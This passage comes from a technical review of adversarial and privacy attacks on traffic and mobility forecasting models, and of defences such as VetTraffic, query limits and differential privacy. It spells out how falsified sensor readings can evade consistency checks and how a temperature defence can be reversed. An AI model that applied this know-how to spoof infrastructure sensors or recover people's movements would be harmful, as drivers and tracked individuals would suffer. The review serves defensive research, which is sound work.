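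The residual is the same as before the attack, so if the genuine readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever threshold the operator has set. In the two-meter example, H is a column of two ones and c is 2, so a is 2 for both meters.

The attacker needs to know H and to control the right meters. With m meters and n unknown quantities, control of any m − n + 1 meters is enough, even if they are the worst ones for the attack. In the largest grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated, which had 1,122 meters, that is more than 800. An attacker who could choose the most vulnerable meters needed only four. Introducing a chosen error into one particular part of the state took ten meters in most cases. These simulations used a simplified, linear model of power flow.

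A test that relies only on agreement between readings can miss an attack that falsifies neighbouring detectors together. If three detectors in a row each count 100 vehicles and an attacker changes only the middle count to 80, it disagrees with both neighbours, but if the attacker changes all three to 80, they agree with one another and a gap appears only where the falsified stretch meets unaltered detectors.

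Speeds are easier to falsify, because neighbouring speeds never match exactly and the test has to allow small differences. Suppose traffic is moving at 68 mph everywhere. An attacker could report 66, 64, 62, 60, 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66 mph at nine consecutive sensors. No reading differs from the next by more than 2 mph, yet the middle one is 10 mph too low. The test still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify nine sensors instead of one. A separate data source that the attacker cannot alter would expose the false slowdown, however smooth it was.

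### A classifier and a denoiser

In *Breaking Boundaries* (2023), Ilbert and colleagues trained one network to recognise attacked inputs and another to repair them, instead of checking readings against a rule. Their data were hourly call volumes at 100 base stations in Milan, with seven weeks for training and one for testing. The forecaster predicts each hour's call volume from the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier.

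They trained the parts separately:

1. The forecaster learned from ordinary data only.
2. The classifier learned from equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences. It labels a whole sequence as attacked even if only one of the three values is false.
3. The denoiser learned to turn attacked sequences back into the originals.

In use, sequences the classifier accepts go straight to the forecaster, while flagged ones pass through the denoiser first. The paper calls the attack poisoning, but it alters the inputs of a trained model, so it is evasion as defined here.

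The attacks below could change each value by up to 30% of the range of call volumes in the training data. The figures are mean squared errors on rescaled data:

| Sequences attacked | Values altered in each | No defence | Adversarially trained | Classifier and denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 |
| 20% | 1 of 3 | 0.0212 | 0.0513 | 0.0251 |
| 50% | 2 of 3 | 0.0434 | 0.0532 | 0.0377 |
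| 100% | 2 of 3 | 0.0690 | 0.0555 | 0.0495 |
| 100% | 3 of 3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |

The defence raised the error on clean data by only 9%, while the adversarially trained model's error nearly tripled. This comparison favours the defence because the adversarially trained model had learned only from attacked sequences. The defence was slightly worse than no defence against light attacks. It did best when attackers altered two of the three values in many sequences, but plain adversarial training did better when they altered everything.

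The classifier was much less accurate than these errors suggest. In one version, it wrongly flagged 39.07% of clean sequences, but this barely worsened the forecasts, presumably because the denoiser changes clean sequences very little. A system that discarded flagged data would have lost more than a third of its genuine inputs.

The classifier's score on mixed data is also oddly high. The version shown in the table correctly labelled about 61% of sequences when all were clean, 68% when all had one altered value, and 83% when the two kinds were mixed evenly. If it labelled each sequence independently, the score for the mixture should lie between the other two. Its labels may have depended on which other sequences it processed at the same time, which would make its accuracy on a live feed hard to predict.

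The attacks targeted only the ordinary forecaster, not the classifier or the denoiser. An adaptive attacker could design readings to get past all three. Ilbert and colleagues argue that a near-perfect classifier and denoiser would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. This is true almost by definition, but the power-grid result suggests why such a classifier may be unachievable.

### How VetTraffic works

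Zhang's 2026 study includes a defence called VetTraffic, designed to counter the congestion-shaped attack on road networks. It looks for sensors whose readings are inconsistent with the surrounding traffic, then helps the forecaster discount those readings.

1. **Residuals.** For every sensor, the system subtracts the average of the upstream neighbours from the sensor's reading, and does the same with the downstream neighbours. If a sensor reads 58 mph while its upstream neighbours average 68 and its downstream neighbours 66, the residuals are −10 and −8. A third value measures how abruptly the sensor's own trend changes.
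2. **Suspicion score.** A small graph neural network turns these values into a score between 0 and 1 for each sensor. It learns from examples in which Zhang has labelled the falsified sensors.
3. **Added input features.** Another small network, the adapter, receives the raw readings, the scores, the neighbour averages and the residuals. It calculates a correction, which the system adds to the readings before they reach the forecaster. The correction is zero when training begins, so the system starts out identical to the forecaster without a detector.
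4. **Frozen forecaster.** The forecaster has already had adversarial training on the congestion-shaped attack. Its parameters now stay fixed, and only the detector and the adapter learn. Every training step uses a fresh attack designed against the whole system.

Zhang keeps the version with the lowest error under attack on validation data. If the detector never helps, that is the original forecaster.

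The adapter lets the forecaster use both a suspicious reading and the evidence against it, instead of trusting the reading or replacing it. Replacing it with the neighbours' average fails when the attacker has falsified the neighbours too. For example, if a sensor reads 58 mph and its neighbours falsely read 60 and 62, their average is 61, still well below the true speed of 68.

### Tests of VetTraffic

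VetTraffic had a lower error than adversarial training on the same attack in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The table includes the two exceptions. The wider attack also falsifies sensors two connections away from the target road, which neither defence had met in training. Errors are for the target road, in mph or, on PeMS-D4, vehicles per five minutes:

| Model and benchmark | Same attack: adversarial training | Same attack: VetTraffic | Wider attack: adversarial training | Wider attack: VetTraffic |
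|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 14.3 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 13.7 | 12.6 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 | 21.7 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 59.3 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 20.9 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest, with a median reduction in error of about 12% under the familiar attack across the 15 combinations. On PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet still had an error of 11.9 mph, about six times the 1.9 mph it had without an attack. In one case an older method, RDAT, did better than both, holding STTN's error on PeMS-D4 to 13.6 vehicles, compared with 17.2 for VetTraffic.

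Most of the gain on PEMS-BAY came from the residuals. The full detector lowered Graph WaveNet's error from 14.2 to 11.8 mph, but without the residuals it lowered the error only to 13.8 mph. On PeMS-D4, which records vehicle counts, the detector without residuals did slightly better.

Zhang argues that the detector's advantage grows as an attack departs from the training examples. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the advantage grew from 2.7 to 3.5 mph as the attack widened from one connection to three. For STGCN, it rose from 1.1 mph at one connection to 3.3 at two, then fell to 2.0 at three. At three connections, STGCN's error with the detector was 32.8 mph, so the defence had largely failed.

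In another test, the attacker tried to fake a jam while keeping the suspicion scores low. This raised Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Zhang considers this a small gain for the attacker, since the error stayed below the 14.2 mph reached with adversarial training alone. But the attack removed about three-quarters of the benefit of adding a detector.

The error also rose with the attacker's computing time, from 5.1 at 10 steps to 23.8 at 80. Zhang presents the steady rise as a sign that the defence does not simply block the attacker's gradient calculation. It also means that the main tests, which stopped at 40 steps, probably understate the error an attacker could cause with more steps.

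To test whether the detector mistakes genuine congestion for an attack, Zhang ran it on the slowest quarter of ordinary inputs. It flagged none of them, compared with 62% to 100% of attacks, and its AUC for distinguishing the two was at least 0.996. This is the most encouraging result, but the slowest quarter of freeway traffic is mostly routine rush-hour congestion. A sudden crash beside a single sensor could produce residuals much more like those from an attack, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector might misjudge some genuine events.

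Large errors remain despite such good detection, partly because detecting a false speed does not reveal the true one. In some settings the detector also missed over a third of attacks.

### The corridor case completed

On the five-sensor freeway corridor described earlier, true traffic was moving at 68.1 mph and the false readings showed 58.6. The last column is calculated from the forecasts:

| Defence | Forecast, mph | Error, mph | Extra travel time |
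|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 37.1 | 120% |
| Adversarial training on this attack | 53.9 | 14.2 | 26% |
| VetTraffic | 60.3 | 7.8 | 13% |

The detector roughly halves the extra travel time that remains after adversarial training, to 13%. Whether that would still divert drivers depends on how close the alternative routes are.

A forecast that simply repeated the false reading of 58.6 mph would be 9.5 mph too low. The adversarially trained model had a larger error because it still predicted that the slowdown was the start of a jam. VetTraffic had a slightly smaller error than the repeated reading. Here it mainly stopped the forecaster from amplifying the false readings, and it recovered only a little of the true speed.

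The detector flagged the corridor partly because the attacker, trying to make the false speeds look natural, had made them smoother than real traffic. An attacker who learned this could add some jitter, within the limits the detector-aware test already suggests.

### The burden of false alarms

A network of 325 sensors produces 93,600 readings a day. On a day without an attack, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 94 of them, and one with a rate of 39%, like the Milan classifier's, would flag more than 36,000.

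Suppose an attacker falsifies five sensors for one hour, which makes 60 false readings, and the detector catches 62% of them. The detector then raises about 37 correct flags and 94 false ones that day, so roughly 28% of the day's flags are correct. If such an attack happens once a year, only about one in 900 of the year's flags points to an attack. Zhang's result of no false alarms is not conclusive, because a test would need many thousands of clean readings to distinguish a rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

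An operator could reduce false alarms by grouping flags and responding only when several neighbouring sensors stay suspicious for 15 minutes. Random errors rarely produce this pattern, but crashes and roadworks do, and so do failures of shared equipment such as a communication line. The rule would also miss an attack that needs only ten minutes.

Broken detectors add many more flags. On the day in 2003 when over a third of California's loops were out of order, nearly every correct flag would have meant a fault. Staff who see hundreds of such flags have little reason to suspect that one was caused deliberately. Bickel and colleagues described a similar problem in 2007, writing that attempts to detect accidents from loop data had failed because of high false-alarm rates.

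How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on the response. Slightly down-weighting 94 readings a day would hardly affect the forecasts, and an automatic system can do it at no extra cost. Sending a technician to 94 roadside cabinets a day is impossible. Dropping the readings allows fewer false alarms than down-weighting but more than site visits, and it could help an attacker who wants to hide a genuine jam.

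## Limiting access to the model and adding noise

Operators can defend against privacy attacks by restricting what people get from the model, or by adding noise so that its outputs reveal less about any one person. Screening traffic data for false readings does not stop these attacks, because the attacker does not send any.

### What each restriction removes

| Restriction | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still do |
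|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Anonymous queries | Query through registered or stolen accounts |
| Query limits | Searches that try thousands of inputs | Search slowly, or spread queries over many accounts |
| Hidden confidence scores | How strongly the model prefers one answer to another | Work from the top-ranked answers |
| Rounded or coarser outputs | Small differences between answers | Make larger changes or more queries |
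| Delayed release | Knowledge of where people are now | Infer past movements and routines |
| Restricted model files | Parameters and exact gradients | Query the running service |

A model file can reveal training data as well as parameters. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) points out that a support vector machine contains some of its training records because it needs them to make predictions.

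A query limit would slow the campus inversion attack described earlier, in which the attacker tries combinations of building and length of stay for each missing visit. With about 150 buildings and 24 possible lengths (ten-minute steps up to four hours), the search takes up to 3,600 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch it to up to 36 days, although the attacker can shorten it by skipping unlikely buildings. The limit fails if accounts are easy to create, since an attacker with 1,000 accounts, as in the Waze study, could make 100,000 queries a day.

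The attacker in the campus study was the service provider, which can ignore any limits it sets on its own access, so the user's phone has to enforce them. Pelican, Atrey and colleagues' system for training and running personal models, makes this possible. The phone adapts a general model to its owner. If the phone keeps the adapted model, the provider sees only the predictions the phone sends. Adapting the model took about six seconds on a low-powered computer, compared with four and a half hours to train the general model on a server.

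### Less protection against evasion

These restrictions do less to stop an attacker who wants to cause a wrong forecast, because the attacker can design the attack on a surrogate model trained on public data, as in the transfer attacks described earlier.

Restrictions do hinder attackers who have to query the real model. Zhu and colleagues' attack estimates gradients from pairs of queries, and in the earlier example the two forecasts differed by 1.2 mph. If the service rounded forecasts to the nearest 5 mph, the two would be identical about three-quarters of the time, so the attacker would need many more queries. Rounding makes no difference to an attacker with a surrogate model, who can calculate exact gradients on that model instead.

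### A layer that sharpens confidence scores

Pelican also changes the confidence scores. Before a model turns its raw scores z into probabilities, an extra layer divides them by a number T, called the temperature:

confidence in building i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences. Suppose a model gives three buildings probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Building | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
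|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 60% | 78% | 99.9% |
| Gym | 30% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Café | 10% | 2% | Under 0.001% |

With a low temperature, most of the scores that the inversion attack compares are close to 0 or 1, so they carry less information.

In Atrey and colleagues' tests, the layer reduced leakage by 46% to 54% for models adapted from a general one, and by 75% at best. The attack then succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with five guesses. Lowering the temperature helped less and less beyond a certain point.

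They argue that accuracy stays the same because the buildings keep their order, but they don't report measuring it separately. The argument holds only if the model stores the scores precisely enough. If it rounded the last column to whole percentages, the gym and the café would both score zero, and the service could no longer determine which came second.

That precision also lets an attacker undo the defence. Raising each score in the last column to the power 0.1 and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives back 60%, 30% and 10%. The attacker needs to know T, which Atrey and colleagues assume is secret. However, the provider could probably make a good guess, because it trained the general model and knows how spread out its scores normally are. If the personal model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider may also be able to read T from the file or remove the layer. The tests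 did not include any of these attacks.

### Attacks that use only the top answers

Hiding the scores would prevent this reversal, but the attacker may need only the top answer. In the earlier example, the attacker has to guess whether a student came to the library from the café, the gym or the clinic. If the model ranks the library as the most likely next stop after the gym or the clinic, but not after the café, the attacker can rule out the café. The student visits the gym three times as often as the clinic, so the attacker guesses the gym, the same answer as with full scores.

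An attacker can also use repeated queries in place of the missing scores. If the model ranks the library first for 20 of the 24 possible lengths of stay at the gym, but for only five of the 24 at the clinic, those counts give a rough measure of its confidence.

The attacker can also ignore the model and guess the buildings a student usually visits. A student's five most visited buildings probably account for more than 40% of visits, so the sharpened scores may have made the attack less accurate than this guess. An attacker who noticed this would ignore the scores, so the real protection may be smaller than reported.

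### Differential privacy

Access controls work against particular methods of attack. Differential privacy instead limits how much any published result can depend on one record, whatever the attacker does with it. Kohli and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised method A satisfies it if

P(A(d) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d′) is in O)

for every set of possible results O and every two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a given trip in the data as without it. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that the trip was in the data could become at most 62% sure.

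For counts, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. One trip changes a trip count by 1, so ε = 0.5 gives a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 trips.

That is 57% of a count of 5 but only 0.06% of a count of 5,000. The noise is at least 5 trips in either direction about 8% of the time, enough to turn a count of 5 into zero or 10. This hardly matters for a freeway detector that counts hundreds of vehicles every five minutes, but it matters much more for the taxi data that Ozeki and colleagues used, where demand ranged from 0 to 20 an hour in each cell.

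Kohli and colleagues tested the method on tables of trips between regions, which they built from mobile phone records. After adding the noise, they also set every count below 15 to zero. In their 2020 data from Afghanistan, 74% of the counts between provinces and 98% of those between districts were below 15 before the noise was added. The tables therefore lose most of the routes with few trips, where one traveller is easiest to identify.

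The noise also affected decisions more in smaller areas. In a simulated epidemic, health officials used the tables to decide where to impose restrictions. With ε = 0.5, they made the same decision as with the original data 96% to 99% of the time for provinces, but 72% to 91% for districts.

### One trip or a whole history

The guarantee above protects one trip. Privacy losses add up across a person's trips, so somebody who makes 14 trips, the average number between provinces in the 305 days of Afghan data, has a total privacy loss of 14 × 0.5 = 7. Kohli and colleagues write that an attacker then learns at most seven times more than if the person's data had not been used, but by their own formula the factor is e⁷, or about 1,100. The guarantee would still allow an attacker who began at 50% to become 99.9% sure that the person was in the data, though actual leakage may be far lower.

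Protecting a person takes more noise than protecting a single trip. The publisher first limits how many trips each person can contribute, then multiplies the scale of the noise by that limit. With a limit of six trips a day and ε = 0.5, the scale rises from 2 to 12 and the standard deviation to 17 trips. In data from the 2015 battle of Kunduz, protecting people instead of single trips raised the error in the total number of trips out of the area from 2.5% to 18%. But in data from after an earthquake in Rwanda, the tables that protected people were slightly more accurate than those that protected single trips.

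Even this limit applies to each day separately. To protect a person's whole week with a total ε of 0.5, the publisher would have to divide it among seven days. The noise would then have a scale of 84 and a standard deviation of about 119 trips, compared with a standard deviation of 2.8 trips for protecting one trip.

### Membership tests with and without noise

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether the noise stops membership inference. They chose 100 phone users and trained a separate classifier for each, using half of the 305 days. The classifier then had to identify the days in the other half when that person had travelled between provinces. The table gives the average AUC for the more successful of two types of classifier, where guessing scores 0.5:

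| Data used to train the attack | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 0.643 | 0.626 | 0.628 |
| Tables with noise | – | 0.634 | 0.636 |

The attack was weak even without noise, and adding noise barely weakened it further. The noise helped even less when the attacker trained on noisy tables and could learn to compensate for it.

This is poor evidence about whether the noise hides individuals. The test compared days when a person travelled with days when they did not, so the classifier may have learned to recognise days when many people travel, a pattern that differential privacy isn't meant to hide. Ten times as much noise made almost no difference, which fits this explanation. If the attack had relied on one person's trip among those of seven million phone users, the extra noise should have made a large difference.

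Guan and colleagues' attack on published counts, described earlier, is a more serious warning, because it worked despite added noise.

Developers can also add noise while training a model. In DP-FedAvg, a form of federated learning, the server adds noise when it combines the participants' updates. In the taxi study, DP-FedAvg protected strongly against membership inference but predicted demand less accurately than models that each operator had trained alone, so a taxi firm would get better forecasts by not taking part. The study had only five operators, and the noise might reduce accuracy less in a system with thousands of participants.

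### A noise budget that follows the risk

Gradient inversion works best early in training, so spreading the noise evenly over all rounds may waste some of it. Zheng and colleagues proposed varying the noise from round to round. In each round, before training the model, a phone replaces its true location with one from a list of plausible places, which can include the true one. The probability of choosing a place at distance D from the true location is proportional to exp(−εₜD/2), where εₜ is the privacy budget for that round. With three places at distances of 0, 1 and 2, the phone keeps its true location 67% of the time if the budget is 2, but only 42% of the time if it is 0.5.

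Each round gets a share exp(−γ) of the remaining budget. γ is higher when the attack succeeds more often or needs fewer steps, so riskier rounds get a smaller share and more noise. For example, if the total budget is 10, a risky first round with γ = 2 gets 13.5% of it, or 1.35. A safer second round with γ = 1 then gets 36.8% of what remains, or 3.18.

With γ = 1, this rule leaves only 1% of the budget after ten rounds, so the latest rounds could get the most noise even though they leak the least.

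The table compares the method with DP-SGD, a general method that limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to it. The data are New York bus records. The success rates come from the first paper and the average errors, apparently in metres, from the later one:

| Total ε | Attack success: DP-SGD | Attack success: adaptive budget | Attack error: DP-SGD | Attack error: adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
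| 1 | 6% | 9% | 4,960 | 1,586 |
| 10 | 23% | 23% | 1,523 | 953 |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 251 | 65 |

The two methods protect about equally well, measured by the attack's success rate. Zheng and colleagues write in the later paper that their method usually leaves the attacker with a larger error, but their figures show a smaller error, and so weaker protection, at every budget on all three datasets. They also report that their method predicts more accurately than rival methods at the same attack success rate, which would be useful if others can reproduce it.

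A total ε of 10 allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is close to meaningless. But the attack succeeded only 23% of the time, compared with 65% in a test without a defence. Noise can evidently make a known attack much less successful without guaranteeing protection against a better one.

Setting the privacy budget, ε, by attack risk could also leak information, since Kohli and colleagues warn that an ε chosen from private data can reveal something about that data. Measuring the risk on other people's public trails would avoid this.

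### When a model may count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. Companies have usually treated trained models as intellectual property, but Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in 2018 that a model vulnerable to inversion attacks may also be personal data.

They compare such a model to pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and a separate key links the codes to people. The GDPR still treats those records as personal data. In an inversion attack, the attacker's prior knowledge of a person works like the key, linking the model's contents to that person. If the argument is right, people could ask what a model holds about them, object to its use or demand erasure. The company would have to secure the model and could keep it only for a limited time.

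Veale and colleagues count an attack as inversion only if it recovers more about people in the training data than it could infer about others. A company would therefore need the non-member comparison described earlier to judge whether attacks on its model meet this definition. An attack on a next-location model adapted to one student is much more likely to meet it than an attack on a forecaster trained on vehicle counts.

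This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and it reports that no such attack was known outside research. Later guidance, in particular the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, is a better starting point for applying the law today.

### Audits and published forecasts

Restrictions that hinder attackers also hinder independent researchers. The memorisation audit of three mobility datasets needed the training trails and the exact probability the model gave to each. An outsider who sees only top-ranked answers cannot repeat the audit, and would have to trust the operator's word that the model reveals little. The operator could give full access to an auditor under contract and coarser answers to everyone else. The auditor could then also leak the data, but for a model of individual movements this is probably better than no outside check.

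Navigation services can't keep their forecasts secret, because drivers need them. Delaying the forecasts doesn't work either, because they are useless after the jam, but a delay of weeks may be acceptable for tables of past trips. Rounding arrival times to the minute makes almost no difference to drivers.

On nearly empty roads, a service could show the usual speed until several vehicles have reported theirs, so that the map doesn't reveal a single driver's speed. This would also have stopped the single simulated vehicle that created a jam on Waze, but an attacker could simulate a few more.
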